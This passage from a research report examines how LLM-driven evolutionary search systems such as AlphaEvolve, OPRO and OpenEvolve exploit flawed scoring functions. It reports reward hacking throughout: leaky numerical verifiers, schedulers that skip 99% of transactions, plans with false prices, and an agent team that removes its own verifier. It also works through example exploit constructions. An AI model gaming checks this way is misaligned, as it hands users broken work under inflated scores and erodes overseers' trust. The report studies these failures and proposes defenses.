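This habit has two opposite effects on exploits. A search that stays near its parents is less likely to reach an exploit far from the starting population. But a model that makes small changes will usually keep most of what a parent contains, including a flaw (a high $c$ in the toy model). The skill that makes a model a good operator on an exact scorer could therefore make it reliably pass on exploits when the scorer is flawed. This is an inference, since the study did not trace what happened to flawed parents.

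The experiment is also limited as evidence about score-blind search. Its prompts showed the parents' scores (level 3 of the four levels of score information), and a model that didn't see them might improve on its parents less often. The experiment used the same scoring functions for selection and for the final results. This is harmless for route length, but the ROUGE-L scores for summaries leave the same doubt as EvoPrompt's. All 15 models are older than the leading models of 2026.

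### Operators that return to the same forms

In *Mutation Without Variation*, most of the chains run without selection contained only a small number of program structures. This supports part of the safety argument, because an operator that produces so few structures may be unable to produce some exploits.

The search can become narrow. In the typical chain, the number of new programs levelled off after 50 to 100 steps, and some chains ended by switching back and forth between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times for each of four instructions, from the same starting program. The instruction "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" led to an average of 52 distinct programs but only six structures. The results for each instruction varied little between repetitions, so the narrowing comes from the combination of model and instruction rather than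 from chance.

This weakens the toy model's assumption that proposals are independent. Suppose an exploit still has an average probability of 1 in 2,000 per proposal, but only because one run in ten settles in a region where its probability is 1 in 200. After 8,000 proposals, 10% of runs contain the exploit instead of 98%, but in those runs it appears early and often. If someone ran 20 such searches, there would be an 88% chance that at least one contained the exploit, and keeping only the highest-scoring result across runs would then favour it.

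The narrowing can also affect whether an exploit survives. A model that tends to restore a conventional structure may remove an oddly written exploit within a few rewrites, but the same tendency will preserve an exploit that already has a structure the model returns to.

The extent of the narrowing varies between language models. Across four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs and one structure in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 distinct programs, counting the starting one, and 225 structures. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. These single-chain comparisons suggest that changing the model could remove any protection a narrow operator had provided. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection might have a similar effect by pushing the search out of its usual forms.

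Their setup could be used to measure $c$ directly. An experimenter could start selection-free chains from known exploits, with and without scores in the prompt, and count how many rewrites each exploit survives.

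## AlphaEvolve and OPRO: what changes when the model sees the scores

AlphaEvolve and OPRO both put scores in the prompt, so a frozen model can look for patterns in them and aim for whatever raises them. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, still uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the parents. In OPRO, short for "Optimization by PROmpting", the model does most of the searching itself by reading a list of earlier attempts with their scores and proposing new ones.

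### Evolving a whole program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the newer system in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*. The user supplies a working program and a scoring function, `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers that AlphaEvolve tries to increase. Comments mark the blocks of code that the model may change, which can be anywhere in the file. In the published example, which trains an image classifier, `evaluate` is outside these blocks, so the model cannot edit it.

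The prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, each with its scores. These are the numbers in the example:

| Program in the prompt | Accuracy | Log-loss score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | 0.796 | 0.230 | 0.513 |
| Current program | 0.862 | 0.387 | 0.624 |

The numbers show how much better the current program is, while a ranked list would show only that it is better. They also show that the last column is the plain average of the other two, so a model could infer that equal gains on either measure are worth the same. These scores are level 3 of the four levels of score information. A prompt can also include the output from running a program, which brings it closer to level 4 when the output shows where the program failed. Users can add equations, code or research papers to the prompt, and a language model can write further instructions that evolve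 alongside the programs.

The model usually replies with a *diff*, which gives a passage to find and the text to put in its place. One edit in the example changes the method that trains the classifier:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
return optax.adam(learning_rate)
=======
return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Code outside the diff passes to the child unchanged. In the toy model of how exploits spread, $c$ was the chance that a child keeps its parent's exploit. If the exploit is in this unchanged code and the edit doesn't disable it, $c$ is 1. A model that rewrites the whole text might remove the exploit by accident.

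AlphaEvolve stores programs in a database that combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. When the scorer returns several numbers, programs that excel on different measures can all appear in prompts. Novikov and colleagues find that using several measures often improves results even on the one the user cares about, perhaps because the parents are more varied. It also creates more opportunities for exploits, since a program could become a parent by exploiting just one of the measures.

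A full evaluation can take on the order of 100 hours of computing, so users can set up a cascade of tests. Each new program first runs on small or easy cases and moves on to more demanding ones only if it does well. A flaw in the early tests can waste computing time, but it cannot produce a high final score unless the later tests share it. Users can also have a language model grade a quality that is hard to program, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. The language model is then a learned scorer, with the same kinds of weakness as MEMETRON's reward model.

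### Two results and how Google checked them

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation, which tends to give approximate answers. The scorer therefore rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so a method had to be exact to count. As with the cap sets, anyone can check the result algebraically.

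The other result began with a proxy score, which came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory can leave processors idle. AlphaEvolve used the simulator's scores to evolve a short formula that ranks the machines for each job. Engineers then tested the formula on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect after deployment. Google reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in its fleet. A flaw in the simulator could not have produced this figure, because it was measured on the deployed system. The formula also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, which limits the harm a bad formula could do.

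### Ablations that leave the scores in place

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to measure what each contributes. They ran these tests on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

The AlphaEvolve paper reports tests of five reduced versions of the system on matrix multiplication. One put the same initial program in every prompt instead of evolved parents, and another left out the background on the problem. The other three dropped the evolving instructions, allowed changes only to the loss function, or used only a small language model. On kissing numbers, the paper reports tests of only the first two. Every reduced version did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. The paper gives the results as curves without values, so the differences can only be read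 off roughly.

None of these versions keeps the parents and hides only their scores. Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch doesn't isolate the effect either, because Google DeepMind changed so much else at the same time:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Leading models, with better results from better ones |
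| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Previous programs | Programs, scores, feedback and background |
| Scoring | One measure, up to 20 minutes on one processor | Several measures, for hours on many processors |

Many companies now use AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) presented it to cloud customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* while it was in private preview, and Google made it generally available on 9 July 2026. Customers write the scorer, run it on machines of their choice and send the scores back to AlphaEvolve, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

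The quality of the result therefore depends on each customer's scorer. Coolblue, an online retailer, used a score that combined forecast errors over 7 and 28 days and added a strict penalty for predicting too little demand. It reports an error more than 5% lower than its existing forecast's. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routes. These are the customers' own figures, and the announcement gives little detail about independent checks. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, does say though that its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

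### What mathematicians called cheating

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used in the scoring, and others from "leaky" verifiers, which checked a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where it had to hold.

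Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes.

The clearest case comes from the first problem the team attempted. For a function $f$, slide a copy of its graph sideways by a distance $t$ and measure the overlap $\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx$. The task is to make the smallest overlap, over all shifts from 0 to 1, as large as possible relative to the squared area under the graph:

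$$R(f)=\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

If $f$ is 1 between 0 and 2, and 0 elsewhere, the area is 2 and the smallest overlap is 1, at $t=1$, so $R=0.25$. Mathematicians had found a function that reaches about 0.37 and had proved that no function can exceed 0.411.

The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically from values at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Such an exploit is easy to recognise here because any score above the proved upper limit of 0.411 must be wrong, but on a problem without a proved limit it could be mistaken for a discovery.

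An invented scorer with a simpler gap shows how this can happen. It calculates every area exactly but tests only the shifts $0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. Let $f$ be a comb of 21 blocks, each of height 1 and width 0.01, starting at $0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 2$. The total area is 0.21. The blocks line up at every tested shift, and the overlap is smallest at $t=1$, where 11 blocks coincide and give 0.11. The score is $0.11/0.21^2\approx 2.49$, about six times the proved limit. No blocks overlap at $t=0.05$, which the scorer doesn't test, so the true value is 0.

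If they were to try the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on steps of a fixed width $h$. Between one multiple of $h$ and the next, the overlap of such a function changes in a straight line, so its smallest value always falls at a multiple of $h$ (provided that $1/h$ is a whole number). If the heights of the steps are $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and none is negative, the scorer can calculate $R$ without sampling error:

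$$R=\min_{0\le k\le 1/h}\frac{\sum_i a_i a_{i+k}}{h\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}$$

The comb is a step function with $h=0.01$. The repaired scorer tests all 101 shifts, finds one with no overlap and gives the comb a score of 0.

The team did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction worked on closely related ones. In one of them, a function with 50,000 steps raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961. That function is also highly irregular, so a strange-looking function is not necessarily an exploit. The record is valid because the restricted problem can be scored exactly.

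### Cheap checks during the search, better ones afterwards

An exact scorer can be too slow to run on every candidate. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer they call leaky, which used ordinary rounded arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Another problem required the largest value of a polynomial on a circle. The search estimated this value from sample points, which can only underestimate it, and the team rechecked the finished polynomials on a finer set of points.

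The researchers accepted arrangements of points on a sphere if a measure of error was below $10^{-8}$. These arrangements are strong candidates, but the researchers left it to future work to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. For kissing numbers, by contrast, they could use known mathematical results to turn a sufficiently accurate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve used this method to raise the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

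The mathematicians took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. The experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that best led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematicians may have been faster partly because a published mathematical problem already states exactly what counts as a solution. They don't report how often the system cheated. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, has also produced exploits.

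### Programs that query the scorer themselves

After the failure on their first problem, the mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. In this mode, the model writes a program that searches for a solution within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, instead of a solution itself. The program's score is the score of the best solution it finds. One program can examine millions of possible solutions without calling the language model again.

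On at least some problems, the evolved program could also run the scoring function many times before it returned an answer. Hiding the scores from the language model would then give little protection, because the model could write an ordinary optimisation routine without seeing any scores, and that routine could find a leak in the scorer by trial and error. A dependable scorer matters more in this mode than when the model proposed each function directly.

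### How much a frozen model can infer

In some of the mathematicians' experiments, the model inferred much of what the scorer rewarded. For one problem on prime numbers, they told it only that a hidden evaluation function had something to do with number theory, and asked it to look at its previous best function and guess the general form of the solution. The model identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying primes, as important, and its best score was 0.938, compared with a known 0.9926. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the selected parent, which may have been enough to suggest the answer.

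Telling the model what score was attainable also made a large difference. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the geometry lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a plane of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only on the order of $q\log q$ points. When the team reran the experiment and told the model that about $q^{3/2}$ points could be left out, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the target. For $q=10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, the new sets leave out about eleven times as many points as the old ones.

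This is close to a test of score information, since the only stated change was one line in the prompt. But that line gave the model an achievable score rather than the scores of its earlier programs, and it could have led the model to recall a published construction. The line was also true, and the scorer was sound. If a user asked for 0.5 in the overlap problem, where the limit is 0.411, the model could meet the target only by exploiting the scorer.

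Having access to the scorer did not always lead to an exploit. In one test the model had to stack $n$ blocks of length 1 so that the top one stuck out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The true maximum is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

The model's reasoning used variable names from the scorer's code, so it had evidently seen it. The code accepted blocks that hung slightly past their balance point, to allow for rounding errors. With four or more blocks, a program that used this tolerance at every level could have scored just above the true maximum. The model's program instead balanced each block exactly and then moved the whole stack back by twice the tolerance, so it scored just below the maximum. One well-known puzzle is little evidence about how models behave in general, especially since the possible gain was tiny.

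### OPRO: a search through a list of scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. Each prompt describes the task and lists earlier solutions with their scores, from worst to best. The model proposes several new solutions, the scorer evaluates them, and the program adds them to the record for the next step.

In one experiment, the model had to find the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of a line that best fits 50 data points. The prompt contained neither the points nor the formula for the error, because a model could often calculate the answer directly from the formula. It contained only the 20 best pairs of $w$ and $b$ so far, with their errors. Every search started from five pairs with values between 10 and 20. The table gives GPT-4's averages over five runs:

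| True $w$ and $b$ | Steps to the best pair | Different pairs tried |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| 3 and 5 | 12.2 | 33.0 |
| 25 and 23 | 12.2 | 44.2 |
| 2 and 30 | 38.0 | 99.0 |
| 36 and −1 | 50.4 | 116.4 |

Even for the most distant line, GPT-4 tried far fewer pairs than an exhaustive search would. If the error fell as the pairs went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. A frozen model can therefore optimise a number that appears only in its prompt. When the number is a flawed proxy, the same ability can lead to *in-context reward hacking*. Without any training, the model learns from the prompt what raises the score and produces more of it at the expense of the real goal.

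The order alone could have given the direction of the next step, as in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues with sorted bit strings. The numbers add information about distance. If the errors at 7, 6 and 5 are 9, 4 and 1, they fit a curve that reaches its lowest point at 4. A ranked list of the same three values would give a reason to continue in the same direction, but wouldn't indicate where to stop. The regression experiment didn't include a run with the order but without the numbers, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4 relied on the numbers.

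OPRO was much weaker on larger problems. All three models, which date from 2023, found the shortest route through 10 cities in every test. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11.0% longer than the shortest and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, while a simple rule that inserts one city at a time gave routes 9.8% longer. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates two causes of such failures: not grasping the structure of a problem, and making errors while carrying out the solution. The first would also limit deliberate exploitation, because a model that cannot tell how the score depends on its answer cannot target a flaw in the scorer.

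Yang and colleagues mainly used OPRO for the same task as EvoPrompt, finding instructions for a language model. Their prompts also include a few sample questions from the training set, which EvoPrompt's do not. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" reached 80.2% on the test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. The test questions were not in the training set, so the improvement was real even though the model was shown scores during the search. The improved prompts also worked on other mathematics benchmarks.

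The scores in OPRO's prompts have the same kind of sampling noise as EvoPrompt's scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which follows the original procedure, estimates each instruction's accuracy on 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions, or about 260. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Because OPRO includes the scores in the prompt, a two-point lead due to chance can also make the model copy an instruction's wording.

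### Exploits that need visible scores

Most of the exploits described so far can arise without the model seeing scores. A function that fools numerical integration can begin as a chance variation and spread by selection, as GenProg's empty list did. AlphaEvolve normally includes scores in its prompts, so the mathematicians' irregular functions may have come from the model's reasoning, but there was no run without scores in the prompts to compare them with. FunSearch's clean record on cap sets can't serve as that comparison, because its scorer counted whole vectors rather than estimating integrals.

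Visible scores help most when the model has to learn something about the scoring rule that a ranking hides. Suppose that the newspaper's prompt contains these three summaries:

- "The council closed the bridge." (3 points)
- "The council closed the old bridge." (3 points)
- "The council closed the bridge on Monday." (4 points)

A model that sees the scores can infer that "Monday" adds a point and "old" adds nothing. After enough comparisons, it could write a sentence that contains all ten words, whether or not the sentence is true. If the model couldn't see the scores, the search could still reach the same sentence by adding one word at a time, because each added word raises the score and selection would keep it. Hiding the scores would make this exploit slower to find but wouldn't rule it out.

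Showing the model the scores matters more when an exploit needs several changes at once and each change alone lowers the score. Selection tends to discard the intermediate versions, so a model that can't see the scores has to make all the changes together by luck, while one that has inferred the scoring rule from other candidates' scores can make them deliberately. If an exploit depends on a detail such as a rounding tolerance, it matters more whether the model can read the scorer's code, because the tolerance is written there and the model may not be able to infer it from the scores.

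Showing the model scores could also help expose an exploit. A model that can recall the proved limit of 0.411 could use a parent's score of 2.49 as evidence that the scorer is faulty, which it couldn't do if scores were hidden. It might report the fault, or it might copy the parent. For this problem, the user doesn't have to rely on the model, because the program could stop the search whenever a score exceeds 0.411.

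## An audit of 600 search runs: exploits in the scorers of systems tasks

The mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve did not report how often it exploited their scorers. Researchers at IBM have since counted exploits in three similar systems. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) asked whether evolutionary search still beats independent sampling when both use the same amount of computing. To make the comparison fair, they checked whether the winning programs did their tasks and found that some did not.

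### The searches

The study uses the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search strategies. Each run lasted 200 iterations, so every combination produced 8,000 programs. GPT-5 Mini wrote all the programs, and each task had the same scorer under every strategy.

Three of the tasks come from ADRS-Bench, a set of computer systems problems that grew out of *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Transaction scheduling orders database operations so that they finish quickly. Cloudcast plans how to copy data to several cloud regions cheaply, and PRISM assigns language models to processors. The other two tasks are mathematical. One is to pack circles into a square. The other, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

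The first strategy, OpenEvolve, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with islands and an archive. EvoX also evolves the rule that chooses parents and builds prompts, and AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant of the same kind of search. All three include the program to be edited and part of the archive in the prompt. *EvoX* (2026) describes a database that holds every program with its score and supplies the material for each prompt, so these systems can show the model scores, as AlphaEvolve does.

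For comparison, GPT-5 Mini also wrote 8,000 programs for each task from the task description alone, with no scores, parents or history. A score-blind operator receives more information, because its prompt contains parents chosen by selection.

### Three transactions out of 300

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that must succeed or fail as a whole. Two transactions that need the same record can delay each other, so their order affects the *makespan*, the total time to finish them all. The scorer uses three workloads of 100 transactions each and computes

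$$s=\frac{10^6}{1+\text{makespan}}$$

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper with the same set-up, list the best program that each strategy found in 40 runs:

| Strategy | Makespan | Score | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 227 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | about 200 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 46 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

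AdaEvolve's winner schedules one transaction from each workload and skips the other 99. The scorer accepts this because it only checks that the returned list is a permutation of the transactions in that list, which is always true of a list with one transaction. It doesn't compare the list with the workload.

OpenEvolve's winning program uses the same gap. It drops about 45 transactions from one workload and completes the other two, so its score is only 13% above EvoX's. This makes the exploit harder to spot, because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress, while a score about four times as high as any earlier one is likely to arouse suspicion.

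Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the three-transaction exploit. But someone who launches several runs keeps the highest-scoring program, so the exploit needs to appear in only one of them. If a user had launched $k$ runs, drawn at random from these 40, the chance of ending up with the exploit would be

$$1-\binom{38}{k}\Big/\binom{40}{k}$$

The chance of exposing the flaw is 5% with one run, 15% with three, 44% with ten and 100% with all 40. *Evolution or Illusion?* uses the discovery to argue for launching many runs, since a study with one to three would rarely have exposed the flaw. That is a good argument if someone inspects the winning scheduler, but otherwise the extra runs make the user more likely to adopt one that skips 99% of the work.

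The exploit also distorted average scores. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 points per run and EvoX 4,255. Without its top run, AdaEvolve's average falls to about 4,343, and the other 39 runs still include the second exploit. Most of AdaEvolve's apparent lead therefore came from rare exploits.

*Evolution or Illusion?* also cites AdaEvolve on this task as an example of a search that gains nothing after 40 iterations. The later paper notes that the exploit appeared early and cheaply, so the search probably plateaued because it had already found the exploit. A program that schedules one transaction per workload has almost nothing left to improve. A user who stopped every run at 40 iterations because of this example would be basing the cutoff on how long the search took to find a flaw in the scorer.

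The exploit could also spread through the population within a run. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The model is unlikely to have rediscovered the exploit independently each time, because only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program. Most of the 69 programs must have inherited it, as the toy model predicts when rewriting seldom removes a flaw.

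### Re-running the programs

The logs recorded each scheduler's score but not how many transactions it had scheduled, so Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted the transactions. They applied the same test to evolved programs and to independently sampled ones.

The comparison uses the best score at every level of spending, so an exploit that led partway through a run could distort it even if another program won in the end. Oved and colleagues therefore went through each run in order, tracking the best valid score so far, and re-ran a program only if it would beat that score. This reduced the re-runs from 200 per run to about six. They would not have needed any if the original scorer had stored the number of scheduled transactions.

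Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling at equal cost. After the audit, it was 1.02 times. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

In three runs, the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues dropped those runs. An audit like this can remove exploits from the results, but it can't recover the valid programs that the search might have found if it had not spent its iterations editing exploits. Finding those programs requires checking for exploits during the search.

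The table gives the number of runs whose own best program was an exploit, combined over the three strategies.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by an exploit | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
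| Cloudcast | Plans with false prices | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because the researchers excluded them first |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | None |

These counts are minimums. They leave out exploits that never became the best program of a run, and seven Cloudcast winners would not run a second time. The scorers for the two mathematical tasks check the output themselves. The Heilbronn scorer, for example, rejects any answer that places a point outside the triangle.

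PRISM had by far the most exploits, probably because its score depends much more on memory pressure than on serving requests. The score is the share of requests served plus the reciprocal of the highest memory pressure on any processor. Good programs score about 26.26, and the share of requests contributes at most 1 point. A program that serves 2% of requests instead of all of them loses 0.98 points, but a 4% fall in memory pressure adds more than that. Serving fewer requests would be an easy way to reduce the pressure. Without the exclusion, keeping the best of many runs would have returned such a program under all three strategies.

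### A price supplied by the candidate

Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region, and the charge depends on the route. A Cloudcast program takes a description of the network and its prices and returns a plan for sending data from a source to several destinations. A good plan might send one copy to a cheap intermediate region and distribute it from there.

The flaw is that the simulator calculates the bill from the link prices in the submitted plan instead of those in the network supplied with the task. Suppose a link costs 9 cents per gigabyte and a program's plan lists it at 1 cent. If the plan sends 300 gigabytes over that link, the true cost is $27, but the simulator charges $3. All the data still arrives, so the plan passes a test of whether every part reached its destination.

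Running a Cloudcast program again produces the same plan, the same false price and the same excellent score. Re-running exposed the bad schedulers because the auditors newly measured the number of transactions. Oved and colleagues found the false prices by comparing the submitted links with the original network. This check is independent because the candidate did not supply the network data.

One of the two programs with false prices was the best that EvoX found on this task. Removing it lowered EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%, a small enough change that the original figure would have seemed plausible. It is unclear whether the model set the prices low on purpose. A program that rebuilds the network and fills in a default price could make the same error by accident, and selection would still favour it.

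The flaw also affected searches with another developer's model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, three Cloudcast winners had false prices. None of the 118 transaction schedulers they checked left anything out, although the difference from the earlier rate of three in 120 could be due to chance.

### Programs written without scores or parents

The independent samples could help show where exploits come from. The model had no scores or parent to work from when it produced them, so any exploits among them would have come from its own tendencies and the task description. However, Oved and colleagues do not report how many independent samples contained exploits, so readers cannot compare the exploit rates of the two groups.

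For transaction scheduling, the published ratios suggest that no sampled program used the three-transaction exploit, which schedules just one transaction per workload. If 21,277 points is 5.06 times the sampled programs' best score, that best score is about 4,205. A single program with the exploit would have raised it to roughly 21,000. The audit also left EvoX's ratio unchanged, as expected if no exploit had the top score among the sampled programs. Some of them may still have dropped a few transactions without reaching the top score.

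Even so, this is weak evidence that independent sampling is safer. The evolved runs on this task contained 24,000 proposals, and three runs ended with an exploit. If each exploit came from a single discovery, that is one discovery per 8,000 proposals. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain no exploit 37% of the time. Finding none in 8,000 would also be compatible with a rate as high as about one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

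PRISM would give a better comparison because its exploits were much more common and its logs record the share of requests served. Someone with the logs could count the sampled programs that serve hardly any requests and compare them with the first such program in each evolved run. Later programs in a run may have inherited the exploit, so including them could count one discovery several times.

Such a count would still not isolate the effect of showing scores, because evolution adds parents as well as scores to the prompt. Isolating it would require runs that keep the selected parents but hide their scores. The AlphaEvolve tests also lacked such runs.

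Keeping the best of the 8,000 sampled programs is also selection (best-of-n), but an exploit among them cannot enter later prompts and produce dozens of descendants.

### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Most earlier comparisons gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues compared them by token count instead. An evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and strategy, while an independently sampled one used between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolution's prompts are longer because they include earlier programs, which tend to grow during a run. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling can make nearly six times as many attempts.

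With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations. Sampling led by 1%, which is within the margin of error, on Cloudcast with OpenEvolve. On the other three, all for the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that a long series of edits to a good program helps on Heilbronn, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

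Both methods keep their highest-scoring program, so the comparison measures what evolution adds beyond best-of-n, mainly by putting selected programs back into the prompt. On transaction scheduling, evolution raised the score of valid schedules by 2% to 4%. The same process had given AdaEvolve an apparent lead of 406%, so nearly all of selection's apparent benefit on this task came from an exploit.

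The leads may be small partly because the comparison was short. It had to stop when the sampled programs ran out, after about a fifth of the tokens used by the evolutionary runs. By then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best transaction score by only 0.44%, although it raised the best Cloudcast score by 3.63%.

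The choice of model mattered as well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast and by 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling, even after the audit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which Oved and colleagues tested only on the mathematical tasks, it led by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1% to 7% on circle packing. Evolution can therefore add a good deal of real quality, but how much it adds depends on the model as well as the task and the strategy.

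Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, also found mixed results with equal token budgets. They compared 12 simple evolutionary designs with a control in which the model repeatedly edited the same starting solution and was never shown its own results. The control beat some of the designs but not all, and the best design depended on the task and the model. They got more consistent gains by using part of the budget for independent edits and starting evolution from the best of those. This could also introduce exploits at the start of evolution, because an exploit among the independent edits would probably score high enough to enter the first population.

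### What the benchmark's authors advise

*Barbarians at the Gate* argues that systems problems suit this kind of search because their solutions are easy to verify. For example, it is easy to check whether a load balancer has scheduled all its assigned tasks. The scorer for transaction scheduling did not include a similar check, although it would have been just as easy, since a program only has to compare two lists.

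The scores that the benchmark's developers later published for this task show no sign of relying on the gap. The highest average was about 4,240, within the range complete schedules can reach.

Cheng and colleagues do warn about weak scorers. They write that the approach is "only as good as the evaluators guiding it" and include reward hacking in their list of common failures. Their clearest example is a search that evolved a team of language model agents for writing software. A separate model looked for failures in the team's work, such as poor coordination or faulty verification, and the score was

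$$\frac{1}{1+F}$$

where $F$ is the number of failures found. The search removed the agent responsible for verification, which left fewer verification failures to count. If a team had three failures in verification and one elsewhere, for instance, removing the verifier would raise its score from 0.2 to 0.5.

On a separate programming benchmark, the original team of agents completed 40% of the tasks. Two evolved versions completed 47% and 53%, but the version without a verifier completed only 30%. Cheng and colleagues had let the search that produced this version change the number and types of agents, and they conclude that users need to choose carefully which parts of a program the model may edit.

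Cheng, Liu and colleagues develop this advice in a longer paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (December 2025). They report that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked sections. On PRISM, one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, a rewrite left out part of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%. The paper does not give the number of exploits under each kind of editing, so it is unclear how much restricting edits helps.

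Restricting edits to a marked section stops the model from changing constants and code that it has no reason to change. It would not have prevented the partial schedules or the false prices, because a function confined to that section can still return one transaction instead of 100, or a network with the wrong prices. The scorer has to check the returned answer against the original task.

The longer paper gives an example of such a repair. The task was to distribute parts of a language model, called experts, across processors, and one program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert. The equivalent rule for schedules is that every transaction must appear exactly once.

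Both papers also recommend adversarial tests, which are deliberately bad answers that a sound scorer should reject. Before starting a search, a user could give the transaction scorer a schedule with one transaction, and give Cloudcast a valid plan with every price set to zero. A high score for either would reveal the flaw before selection could spread programs that exploit it.

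## Repairing the scorer: a cache policy, a cosmology pipeline and a screening model

The scorer for transaction scheduling needed only one extra check. Other faults require a different formula or someone to read the programs. Three projects from 2026 found faults in their scorers, and each tried one kind of repair.

### A cache policy that kept everything

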